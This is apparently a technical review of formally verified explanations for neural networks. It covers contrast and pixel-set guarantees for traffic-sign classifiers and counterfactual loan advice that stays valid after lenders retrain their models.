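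Lenders also have a reason to disclose as little as possible. In the Kenyan experiment, telling participants how the model made its decisions reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, because people changed their behaviour. Models that Björkegren and colleagues had designed to anticipate this lost about 8%. They say that companies usually keep the rule secret and retrain the model from time to time. Retraining can invalidate even advice that an applicant has followed exactly.

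## A traffic-sign classifier that must say what would not change its answer

An engineer who tests a car's sign-recognition network usually wants assurance that it will still recognize a stop sign in glare or at dusk, whereas a rejected loan applicant wants to know how to get a different answer. A semifactual explanation can give the engineer that assurance if someone proves that the explanation holds.

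Leofante and Lomuscio tried this with a convolutional network they trained to classify signs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs taken in widely varying light and weather. The user suggests a range of contrast, α, and a range of brightness, β, and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives every image in those ranges the same class. If it succeeds, the user can adjust α and β with sliders, and each image they produce is a semifactual: "even if the picture were this much darker, the answer would still be 'stop'". If the proof fails, the user gets a counterexample, an image within the ranges that the network classifies differently.

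A semifactual is more convincing when it changes a lot, so the images at the edge of the proved range are the most useful to look at. They also leave the least room for further change. In a range that ends at α = 1.1, an image at 1.05 stays valid if the contrast rises by another 0.05, while one at 1.1 may not. That further change can only be in contrast and brightness, whereas robustness to noisy execution lets every feature deviate separately.

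The proof also does not show that the answer is right. If the network misreads the original photograph, the verifier may prove that the network gives the same wrong answer at every brightness in the range. The check is therefore more useful in tests on labelled photographs than in a moving car, where nobody supplies the correct label.

### Two parameters instead of thousands of pixels

The usual formula for these changes is

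x′ᵢ = α · xᵢ + β,

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose the user allows α between 0.9 and 1.1 and β between −0.05 and 0.05. A pixel with the value 0.5 can then fall to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.40 or rise to 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.60. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 such values. Each has its own range, but they all move together, because the same α and β apply to every one.

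This makes the proof much easier. Suppose a unit in the network detects edges by subtracting one pixel's value from its neighbour's, and the values are 0.3 and 0.5. When contrast and brightness change, β cancels out and the difference is 0.2α, which stays between 0.18 and 0.22. A verifier that let each pixel vary separately over its own range would have to allow for any difference from 0.02 to 0.38. Most of the extra images it would have to cover are speckled ones that no change in contrast or brightness could produce, and one of them might make the proof fail.

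A verifier can instead treat α and β as the network's only inputs. If a unit in the first layer computes w · x + b on the original image, it computes

α · (w · x) + β · Σwᵢ + b

on the altered one, which is linear in α and β. (Cameras also cap pixel values at 0 and 1, but two ReLUs per value can express the cap.) The set to check is now a rectangle. Cutting each side into ten parts gives 100 small rectangles, on which even crude bounds are fairly tight. Cutting the range of each of the 2,352 pixel values just once would give 2²³⁵² boxes.

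Researchers call changes of this kind semantic perturbations, because they correspond to something that can happen to a real scene. But a proof for contrast and brightness doesn't cover anything else that can happen to a sign. A sticker, a patch of mud or a shadow across one half changes only some of the pixels, so no setting of contrast and brightness reproduces it. An engineer could add parameters for some of these changes, but would have to anticipate each one, and each added parameter enlarges the set of images the proof must cover.

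### Pixels that are enough to fix the answer

A proved range of contrast and brightness does not show which part of the sign the network relies on. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for a set of pixels that is enough to fix the answer. A set A qualifies if the network gives the same class to every image that agrees with the original on A and differs from it by at most ε in each of the other pixels. The whole image always qualifies, so the aim is a set with no unnecessary pixels.

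Their program, VeriX, goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those to which the network is least sensitive. For each pixel, a verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same when this pixel and all those already released vary by up to ε. If the proof succeeds, VeriX releases the pixel, so it can also vary in later checks. Otherwise, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation and fixes it at its original value. In Wu and colleagues' example with nine pixels, VeriX releases pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9, which leaves 4, 5 and 8 as the explanation. Each failed proof also yields an image that the network classifies differently, so the user gets a counterfactual for every pixel in the explanation without further computation.

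If an incomplete verifier cannot decide about a pixel, VeriX keeps that pixel in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. On handwritten digits, using an incomplete verifier raised the average size from 181 pixels to 331 and cut the time from 175 seconds to 106.

On traffic signs, VeriX in many cases picked out what a person would expect, such as the arrow in "keep right" or the number in a speed limit. For signs with an irregular dark shape, such as "road work", the white background around the shape was essential. The explanations averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds each, with ε set to 0.5% of the pixel range. That is little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and a twentieth of the amount by which the contrast and brightness change shifts the pixel of value 0.5 in the example above.

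### Proving resistance to one particular mistake

VeriX has to rule out every other class at once. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues object in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) that some mistakes matter far more than others. In their example, the smallest image change that makes the classifier misread a stop sign leads it to answer "no passing", but the dangerous mistake is to answer "speed limit 60 km/h". Their program, ViTaX, lets the user name the class to worry about.

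Let y be the network's answer, t the class that the user has named, and A a set of pixels. The pixels in A may vary by up to ε in any direction, while all the others stay fixed. Let l_y(A) be the lowest score that y can then receive and u_t(A) the highest that t can receive. The network is targeted ε-robust on A if

l_y(A) > u_t(A).

To choose A, ViTaX first computes the gradient of t's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly a small change in that pixel affects the score, and ranks the pixels by the size of the gradient, largest first. It then finds the largest k for which the property holds when A is the first k pixels in the ranking. Adding pixels to A can only lower l_y and raise u_t, so if the property fails for one k, it fails for every larger k, and ViTaX can use binary search. With 16 pixels, it might test all 16 and fail, fail again with the first eight, succeed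 with four, fail with six and succeed with five, so A would be the first five pixels. An image of 784 pixels needs about ten queries, compared with 784 for VeriX.

If the solver is sound and complete, the soundness theorem guarantees that the property holds for the returned set and that this set is the longest prefix of the ranking for which it holds. A different ranking can give a larger or smaller set, so the theorem does not guarantee the best possible explanation.

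As stated, the theorem also requires t to be the strongest rival, with a higher upper bound than any third class. This leaves a gap in the proof, because the condition can fail for a short prefix and hold for a longer one, so binary search could stop too early. Wang and colleagues omit the condition from their main experiments, where the argument for binary search is valid.

The test l_y > u_t is also stricter than it needs to be. Suppose changing some pixels moves both scores together, so that y scores 0.6 + v and t scores 0.5 + v, with v between −0.1 and 0.1. Then y always scores 0.1 higher than t, but the test fails because the lowest score of y is 0.5 and the highest score of t is 0.6. The extra strictness can make A smaller than it should be, but it cannot produce a false guarantee. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would avoid this problem.

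For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the target, ViTaX highlights the side of the arrow's shaft where the head of a right-turn arrow would appear. These pixels can change without producing "turn right", whereas the pixels highlighted in a VeriX picture must stay as they are. The two kinds of picture look alike, so a person could easily confuse them. Wang and colleagues write that user studies are still needed to find out whether experts can act on these explanations.

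### What the comparison measured

Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX and several other methods on 100 test images that the network had classified correctly. One of the other methods was their adaptation of Anchors, a popular program that uses random sampling to find parts of an image that seem sufficient for the answer.

| Images | Method | Fidelity | Noise robustness | Seconds per image | Features selected |
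|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Anchors | 0.57 | 0.56 | 9 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | VeriX | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1,536 | 765 |
| Traffic signs | ViTaX | 0.78 | 0.70 | 47 | 31 |
| Handwritten digits | VeriX | 0.16 | 0.99 | 700 | 472 |
| Handwritten digits | ViTaX | 0.56 | 0.97 | 12 | 121 |

Fidelity measures how far the worst change to the selected pixels raises the score of t, with a deduction if other classes end up above it. VeriX doesn't take the user's chosen class into account, so it inevitably scores badly on fidelity. Anchors came closer to ViTaX on traffic signs and took a fifth of the time, but it offers no proof. In their own tests, Wu and colleagues overlaid each of 100 Anchors explanations for traffic signs on 1,000 other images, and only 15 of the explanations held up.

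ViTaX's 31 features and VeriX's 765 are not directly comparable because they count opposite things. The images have 784 pixels, and each appears to count as one feature. VeriX selects the pixels that must stay fixed, so its 765 leave only about 19 free to vary. ViTaX selects the pixels that may vary, about 31 of them. The two guarantees therefore allow similar numbers of pixels to change, but VeriX's covers every other class, while ViTaX's covers only one. A small ViTaX set also means that the network withstands changes to only a few pixels. Wang and colleagues present small sets as focused explanations, which is reasonable for someone looking for the network's weak spot, but an engineer who wants reassurance should hope for large sets.

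The value of ε also put VeriX at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign tests allowed changes of 25/255, or almost 10% of the pixel range, about 20 times the limit that Wu and colleagues had used. At the higher limit, VeriX returned nearly the whole image, which explains little. Its explanations were less than half as large in Wu and colleagues' tests, although those tests used a different network.

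In the noise test, Wang and colleagues kept the selected pixels fixed, replaced the rest with pixels from images of class t, and measured how often the network did not answer t. VeriX scored higher than ViTaX on traffic signs, 0.93 against 0.70, but the test replaced only about 19 pixels for VeriX, compared with about 753 for ViTaX. ViTaX's guarantee also covers the opposite case, in which the selected pixels vary and the rest stay fixed. The score of 0.70 is therefore consistent with the guarantee, though it shows that changing pixels outside the selected set can often change the network's answer to t.

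ViTaX's speed advantage is easier to accept because it follows from using fewer queries. The comparison with Leofante and Lomuscio is only qualitative, because their method returns whole images and the measures for sets of pixels do not apply to them. Wang and colleagues therefore include the method only in a diagram, which shows its analysis drifting towards the nearest boundary.

### The nearest mistake and the worst one

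The objection behind that diagram has some merit, but only when the general proof fails. If Leofante and Lomuscio's verifier proves that a stop sign is classified the same way throughout a range of contrast and brightness, it has ruled out every other class, including the 60 km/h limit, so a targeted proof could add nothing for that range.

Suppose, though, that changes of up to 2% in each pixel never alter the answer, that slightly larger ones can produce "no passing", and that it takes 8% to produce "60 km/h". An untargeted check stops at 2%, so the engineer learns that the network is fragile but not that the dangerous error requires changes four times as large. A targeted check can establish this, and it would work just as well for contrast and brightness as for separate pixels. The user would ask the verifier to prove only that "60 km/h" does not outscore "stop" for any α and β in the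 chosen ranges.

The targeted guarantee is weaker than Wang and colleagues sometimes suggest. They describe it as a proof that the classification persists, but they prove only that the target class t does not overtake the original class y, so a third class still might. In one of their examples, the original sign is a speed limit of 50 and the target is the end of an 80 limit, and the solver reported that the result was not robust against a speed limit of 60. A full semifactual would require the answer to stay at 50, but the proof supports only the explanation "even if these pixels changed, the network would not classify this as the end of an 80 limit".

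Wang and colleagues also leave the choice of t to the user. This choice can be debatable, even in their own example. They rate "no passing" as a low-risk misreading of a stop sign, but a car that makes that mistake may not stop either. The idea works better for speed limits, where reading 50 as 120 could kill someone, while reading it as 30 is a nuisance. A cautious engineer would check several dangerous classes on the same set of pixels, since a set that is safe against one may not be safe against another. Wang and colleagues name a joint guarantee for several classes as a next step.

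The guarantee concerns the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The traffic-sign network classified 85.35% of signs correctly, so it misread about one in seven even in unaltered images.

### When the solver is not exact

The theorem assumes a sound and complete solver, but most of Wang and colleagues' experiments did not use one. They used NNV, a verification tool that offers several ways to bound a network's scores. Its exact method satisfies the assumption but is slow. Its approximate method, Approx-Star, computes bounds that always contain the true scores but may be too wide to settle whether a prefix has the property. ViTaX treats an undecided prefix as a failure, so every set it returns with Approx-Star still has the proved property but is no longer guaranteed to be the longest possible. On a small network for handwritten digits, Approx-Star took 2 seconds, compared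 with 31 for the exact method, and the average set shrank from 130 pixels to 111.

For their larger networks, Wang and colleagues used CP-Star, which relies on conformal prediction. This technique runs the network on a sample of inputs and sets bounds that should contain a new result with a chosen probability, provided that the new input comes from the same distribution. In their tool description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NNV's developers state that this approach provides only probabilistic guarantees. The soundness theorem therefore does not cover the results for the larger networks, which had up to 694,000 parameters and took less than 70 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues call these explanations "formally grounded", but a rare combination of pixel values could still produce the forbidden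 class, and someone trying to fool the network would look for such a combination.

This problem may have occurred in their comparison of solvers. On the small digit network, CP-Star approved sets of 130.3 pixels on average, slightly more than the exact method's 129.7. The exact method should find the longest prefix that satisfies the property, so unless it ran out of time on some images, CP-Star must have approved at least one set that fails the test. The network might still have given the right answer on every variation of that image, because the test is stricter than necessary, but ViTaX would have reported a guarantee it had not proved.

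Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they obtained the traffic-sign results with Approx-Star, which would provide proofs for the sets of 31 pixels, or with CP-Star, which would provide only a probabilistic guarantee.

### How large a network can be

A single proof takes much less computation than a whole explanation, which may need hundreds of proofs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) note in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that earlier programs could find explanations with no superfluous pixels only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, the verifier repeatedly runs out of time before deciding whether a pixel can be left out, and VeriX then adds that pixel to the explanation.

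De Palma and colleagues change both the algorithm and the definition. Their verifier-optimal explanation sorts the pixels into three groups. The verifier has proved that the invariant pixels can all vary together without changing the answer. For the counterfactual pixels, it has found an image with a different answer, and the unknown pixels are those it could not decide. VeriX fixes an undecided pixel at its original value, whereas the new method lets it keep varying in later queries, which gives the search for counterexamples more room. The explanation therefore separates pixels shown to matter from those left undecided. With a complete verifier, the unknown group is empty.

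Their program, FaVeX, saves time in three ways. It first tests pixels in large batches, halving a batch when the proof fails, and switches to testing pixels one at a time once a batch of one fails. It reuses the way the verifier split the previous problem, which helps on small networks. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search, and changes only the newly added pixel.

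| Network | ReLUs | Images | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | Traffic signs | 352 | 26 seconds |
| Fully connected | 100 | Traffic signs | 287 | 30 seconds |
| Convolutional | about 25,000 | Handwritten digits | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional | about 230,000 | Handwritten digits | 457 | 74 minutes |
| Convolutional | about 230,000 | Small colour photographs | 733 | 109 minutes |

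The rows use different values of ε, so the sizes are not directly comparable. On the largest network, which has 17 million parameters, the old definition took about four hours per image of a handwritten digit and found no counterfactuals. The new definition found them for 207 of the 457 pixels and left 249 unknown.

This is real progress, but it doesn't yet provide explanations for large traffic-sign networks. The traffic-sign results come from networks with at most 100 ReLUs and a reduced set of ten classes. The results for the largest network are averages over only three images, and it was trained to resist small perturbations, which usually makes proofs easier. An explanation with 457 of an image's 784 pixels is also hard for a person to use, although the counterfactual pixels alone are more informative. In De Palma and colleagues' illustration, they show a change that would turn one digit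 into another.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, is the best guide for single proofs. It scheduled its seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. In the 2025 edition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, seven tools completed the evaluation on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, ranging from small controllers that help aircraft avoid collisions to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools could not necessarily prove everything about a network that was included. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the input set than on the number of parameters. So a proof about a few pixels, or about contrast and brightness, can succeed on a network where a proof about all pixels would fail.

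A tool earned ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. If no tool finds such an input, a false proof caused by a programming error can pass as correct, so an engineer with a lot at stake might want two independent verifiers to agree.

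NNV, the tool behind ViTaX, came fifth. α,β-CROWN won. It combines fast bounds computed on graphics processors with systematic splitting, and it supports the residual networks for which Wang and colleagues resorted to CP-Star. ViTaX can work with any solver, so replacing CP-Star with α,β-CROWN is an obvious experiment. ViTaX might then return smaller sets of pixels or take longer, but each set would come with a proof.

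## A lender that retrains its model before the applicant returns

In January a lender refuses an applicant and advises them to earn £10,000 more. By June the applicant has a job that pays exactly £10,000 more, but the lender has retrained its network on the repayment records of a few thousand more borrowers. The boundary between approval and refusal has moved slightly, so the lender refuses the applicant again.

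*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) documented the problem by updating models to reflect changes in the data over time, differences between regions and corrections of errors. Each kind of update could invalidate advice from leading methods. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) responded with ROAR in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, which they describe as the first solution. ROAR is the worst-case method that Pawelczyk and colleagues compared with PROBE. For a neural network, it cannot prove that it has found the most damaging change to the model.

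### Approval by every nearby network

Let θ be the list of all the network's parameters, its weights and biases. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, defined a form of robustness that a verifier can prove. The lender chooses a bound δ. The set Δ then contains every network with the same architecture in which no parameter differs from the original by more than δ. A counterfactual x′ is Δ-robust if

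M_θ′(x′) = "approve" for every θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖∞ ≤ δ.

A one-feature lender shows what this demands. Let u be the applicant's salary rise in units of £10,000, and suppose that the lender approves when

w · u − b ≥ 0, with w = 1 and b = 1.

The smallest rise that is valid advice is u = 1, or £10,000. Retraining may then shift w and b by up to 0.1 each. In the worst case for the applicant, w falls to 0.9 and b rises to 1.1. The score is then 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the lender refuses the application. For the advice to remain valid in this case, 0.9u must be at least 1.1, so u must be at least 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, which is a rise of about £12,222.

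For any δ below 1, the smallest safe rise is (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). It grows faster as δ increases, from £12,222 at δ = 0.1 to £15,000 at 0.2 and £30,000 at 0.5. At δ = 1, the weight on salary could drop to zero, and no rise would be enough.

A stricter version of the definition also requires every network in Δ to refuse the original application. Without this condition, a retrained network might approve the January application unchanged, and the applicant's effort would have been unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues treat the condition as optional.

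### From weights to intervals

Δ contains infinitely many networks, so nobody can test them one by one. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) represents them all with a single network whose parameters are intervals, with each θᵢ replaced by the interval from θᵢ − δ to θᵢ + δ. Given the advice as input, this network outputs a range of possible scores. The advice is Δ-robust if the whole range is on the approval side. If the range crosses the boundary, the result is undefined and the advice has no certificate. For the one-feature lender, a rise of £10,000 gives scores from −0.2 to 0.2 and a rise of £12,500 gives scores from 0.025 to 0.475, so only the larger rise is certified.

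One of Jiang and colleagues' illustrations is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, which computes max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) and approves when the result is at least zero. It refuses the input (1, 2) and approves (2.1, 2) with a score of 0.1. Let every weight shift by up to 0.05, including the two weights of zero that link each input to the other input's ReLU. For the input (2.1, 2), the ranges are as follows:

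| Part of the network | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU | 0.95 × 2.1 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.895 | 1.05 × 2.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.305 |
| Second ReLU | 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2.1 = 1.795 | 1.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 2.1 = 2.205 |
| Score | 0.95 × 1.895 − 1.05 × 2.205 = −0.52 | 1.05 × 2.305 − 0.95 × 1.795 = 0.72 |

The advice fails. If x₂ stays at 2, x₁ must reach about 2.71 to bring the lowest score up to zero, so the required change grows from 1.1 to about 1.71.

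In a deeper network, this unit-by-unit calculation can give too wide a range, as it did for the toy lender. A mixed-integer program avoids the error by giving each unit one variable, v, wherever its output is used. The weights now vary as well as the outputs, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. But the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the weighted sum that reaches a unit must lie between

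Σ(wᵢ − δ)vᵢ + b − δ and Σ(wᵢ + δ)vᵢ + b + δ.

Both limits are linear in v, because w, b and δ are known numbers. The program adds an on/off variable for each ReLU, as in ordinary verification, and minimizes the final score. A minimum of zero or more is a certificate that every network in Δ accepts the applicant, while a negative minimum means that at least one refuses.

The check can be slow. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether some network in Δ refuses is NP-complete. The hardness proof uses networks in which small shifts in certain weights represent the true and false values in a logical formula, so finding a shift that changes the decision amounts to solving the formula. For checking advice, the result settles a question about model change that Artelt and colleagues list as open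 in their survey.

### Building advice that passes the test

Jiang and colleagues use the test to generate advice. Their algorithm runs an existing method and tests the result. If the result fails, the algorithm lets the method go further from the applicant and tries again. It stops after a set number of attempts, so it can miss robust advice that exists. MCE-R is this algorithm applied to an exact search for the closest counterfactual.

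Their other algorithm, RNCE, finds the nearest training example that passes the test. It can then move in small steps along the straight line back towards the applicant, keeping the closest point that still passes. RNCE always returns Δ-robust advice if at least one training example passes.

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, by Jiang, Lan and colleagues, presents a third method, PROPLACE. It applies the alternating procedure that Maragno and colleagues used for noisy execution, with a list of networks in place of a list of deviations. For the one-feature lender, the first proposal is £10,000. The worst network for this proposal has w = 0.9 and b = 1.1. Adding it to the list raises the next proposal to £12,222, which no network in Δ rejects. PROPLACE also restricts the search to a region around robust training examples,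 to avoid recommending a profile that no real applicant resembles.

To compare existing methods, Jiang and colleagues split each of four data sets in half. They trained small networks on one half and treated the other as data that arrives later. They checked each piece of advice against 15 retrained networks and against the formal test. The table gives the results for the HELOC credit data. ST-CE is an earlier method that picks training examples on which the network's decision seems stable. Cost is again the total change in all features.

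| Method | Valid after retraining | Certified for δ = 0.02 | Certified for δ = 0.04 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.019 |
| Closest counterfactual | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0.014 |
| Nearest approved example | 35.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.053 |
| ST-CE | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0.078 |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.454 |
| MCE-R, aiming for 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.031 |
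| MCE-R, aiming for 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.049 |
| RNCE, aiming for 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.150 |

Minimising the change produces very fragile advice. Across the four data sets, between 22% and 63% of the closest counterfactuals remained valid after retraining. ROAR was much more robust, but its advice required about nine times as much change as MCE-R's, and on the other three data sets some of it failed the stricter test. MCE-R's advice requires little change but often combines features in ways that are rare in the data, whereas RNCE's resembles real applications.

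ST-CE's advice remained valid on every retrained network, yet none of it passed the test at δ = 0.04. The test covers the worst combination of shifts in hundreds of parameters, which ordinary retraining is unlikely to produce. A lender that insists on a certificate may therefore ask applicants for larger changes than they will turn out to need.

The networks had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units each. Generating advice for 20 HELOC applicants at δ = 0.04 took 19 seconds with MCE-R and 11 minutes with RNCE. Both methods need the network's weights, and RNCE also needs the training data, so only the lender or someone it trusts can use them.

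### Guarantees for most changes

A lender that can accept a small risk does not need to solve the NP-complete problem. Marzari and colleagues' method, APΔS, draws random networks from Δ and runs each on the advice. If at least 0.5% of the networks in Δ would refuse, the chance that 1,379 random draws all approve is at most 0.995¹³⁷⁹, or about 0.1%. After 1,379 approvals, the lender can therefore be 99.9% confident that more than 99.5% of the networks in Δ approve. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method works on transformers designed for tabular data, which are far larger than the networks in earlier work on the problem.

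For the one-feature lender, a rise of £12,000 is £222 short of the worst-case requirement. If w and b shift independently and every shift within the bound is equally likely, about 0.4% of the networks would reject the applicant after this rise, so it meets the 99.5% standard. The £222 difference is small because the model has only two parameters. In a network with thousands, random shifts mostly cancel out, so advice can meet the same standard while lying much closer to the decision boundary. But retraining does not shift parameters at random. New data from a recession, for instance, could push many of them in directions that lower the same applicant's score.

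In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues consider "naturally-occurring" changes, which can move parameters by any amount provided that the network's output at each point stays the same on average and varies little near the training data. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, can change individual weights a lot without changing any decision. But Marzari and colleagues give an example in which random shifts within a bound alter the average output, so a guarantee for naturally occurring changes does not carry over to bounded ones.

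Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) propose a method called BetaRCE in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees*. The lender specifies which models it might plausibly adopt, including models with a different architecture. BetaRCE samples from these and computes a lower bound on the probability that the advice will still work under the new model. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, look for advice that would lead the model to approve the applicant with high confidence and little uncertainty, and derive a probabilistic guarantee from these two properties.

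### How to add up the changes

The bound in Δ applies to each parameter separately, so all of them can shift by δ at once. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, study bounds on the combined change. If the shifts in w and b can total at most 0.1, the worst case for the one-feature lender is that w falls by the full 0.1. The advice must then satisfy 0.9u ≥ 1, which requires a rise of £11,111 instead of £12,222.

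The same reasoning makes optimal advice easy to compute for linear models. With a limit on the sum of the changes (an L¹ bound), a worst-case change alters only one weight, up or down. With d features there are 2d such cases, and the algorithm finds the best advice for each, then returns the one with the lowest weighted sum of the applicant's effort and a penalty for a low score under the worst-case model. Kyaw and colleagues state the theorem for every L^p bound except L∞, the per-parameter bound, but their argument holds only for L¹. Under an L² bound, which limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, the worst case shifts both w and b, and the safe rise is about £11,530. Their experiments use L¹, so the error does not affect them.

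On two loan datasets, ROAR's price for logistic regression was between 21% and 2,500% above the optimum under the same L¹ bound, so part of the high price of robust advice came from poor optimisation. Kyaw and colleagues also report that switching from L¹ to L∞ raised the price by 14% to 210% for logistic regression and made it at least 18 times as high for neural networks. This comparison is less informative, because a limit of 0.1 on each parameter permits far more change than a limit of 0.1 in total. The L¹ advice has a lower price but protects the applicant against less change in the model. For neural networks, their algorithm also relies on a linear approximation around the applicant, so it no longer guarantees the optimal price.

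Another option is to bound the change in the data. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one data set into another. It considers data sets within a chosen distance of the original and uses random sampling to estimate how often the advice would remain valid. The lender still has to choose the distance, but it may well have a better idea of how far its applicants' incomes could drift in six months than of how far a particular weight could.

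### Whether anyone can know δ

Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to choose δ. The first suits a lender that updates its existing network with a little new data. The lender makes several trial updates and measures the largest change in any parameter after each one. With new data equal to 10% of the held-back half, this change averaged 0.04 on HELOC and 0.091 on another credit data set over five updates. The lender can relate these figures to time if it knows how quickly new records arrive. However, an average is an odd choice for a worst-case guarantee, because individual updates can exceed it.

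The second method is for a lender that retrains from scratch, which can move the parameters arbitrarily far from their old values. The lender raises δ until all its advice for a group of test applicants remains valid under a set of retrained networks. On HELOC this happened at 0.02, half the value from the first method, even though retraining from scratch is the more drastic change. The margin that protects against the worst small shift also happens to protect against larger shifts that are not worst-case. This is useful, but δ becomes a setting that worked in tests, because the proof only covers networks within 0.02 of the original and the lender's next network will probably be further away.

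Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods on four data sets, with five original networks for each data set. They built 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including random shifts in the parameters, retraining on a random resample of the data, retraining from a new random starting point and changing the architecture. The parameter shifts altered 0.95% of the networks' decisions on average. Resampling altered 4.9%, and a new starting point or architecture altered about as many. The certificates thus apply to the mildest kind of change in the study.

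On a breast cancer data set, 94% of APΔS's advice survived bounded shifts in the parameters, but only 11% survived a new random starting point and 16% a new architecture. APΔS's advice also required the smallest changes to the input on every data set, as expected of advice that stays close to the boundary. By contrast, at least 95% of RNCE's advice survived each kind of change to the model on every data set. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, and point out that a different procedure could invalidate much of the same advice without contradicting the certificate.

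The most reliable method in the comparison, RobX, has no such certificate. It runs the current network on random points near the proposed advice and, if the decisions are not stable enough, moves the advice towards a training example where they are. At least 99.4% of its advice survived in every test, but in its more cautious setting its advice required the largest changes of any method.

The right δ depends on what the lender will do next, so nobody can infer it from the network alone. But the lender could fix δ in advance and decline to deploy any update that exceeds it, so that the certificate would cover every update it deploys. It could also keep a list of outstanding advice and run each new network on it before deployment. The simplest option would be to honour its January advice until the end of the year, whatever the new network's output. The applicant would then need no margin, and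 the lender would bear the risk that some of these loans now look unwise. The lender can do none of this if it must correct a serious error in the model at once.

### When following the advice changes the model

The new data can also come from the applicants themselves. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. In past data, good programmers tended to have either a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The company might therefore advise a rejected applicant to publish code more often. Some programs do this automatically every day. If many applicants use them, activity on GitHub no longer indicates skill. The next model then gives it little weight, so the advice becomes invalid because applicants followed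 it.

A bound on the size of the change offers little protection here, because the change targets the feature that the advice relies on. In the one-feature lender, w falls, and as w approaches zero, no value of u is enough.

König and colleagues describe the data for retraining as a mixture,

P_new = α · P_before + (1 − α) · P_after,

where P_before describes the original applicants and P_after describes the rejected ones once they have acted on the advice. Advice is performatively valid if the best possible model for this mixture accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted with the same features, whatever the value of α. They prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, only two things can break this. The advice may tell people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, instead of a cause, such as education. Or the decision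 or the choice of advice may depend on such an effect, even if the advice itself concerns only causes.

In their example of the subtler problem, half the applicants have a degree. The company cannot observe applicants' autonomy, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and those without one if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the rest only the qualified are. The company accepts people who are more likely than not to be qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

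The company advises those it rejects to get a degree. The degree really helps some of them, but they all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less, so only 18% end up qualified. If they make up a fifth of the data when the company retrains, the qualified share of people with a degree and GitHub activity drops from 55% to 43%. The new model then rejects everyone in that group, including those who had a degree from the start.

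König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes is safe under either of two assumptions. In one, the hidden influences are drawn afresh before the next decision, as the weather might be. In the other, the features before and after the change carry the same information about those influences. Otherwise, the company can guarantee validity only by ignoring GitHub activity, which may make its model less accurate.

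They also ran simulations in five artificial settings and one based on real data about college students' grades. They compared three methods: ordinary counterfactual explanations; causal recourse, which accounts for how one change leads to others; and improvement-focused recourse, which recommends only actions likely to make the person qualified. A third of the new model's training data came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% under the first two methods. Under improvement-focused recourse, it did not fall in any setting.

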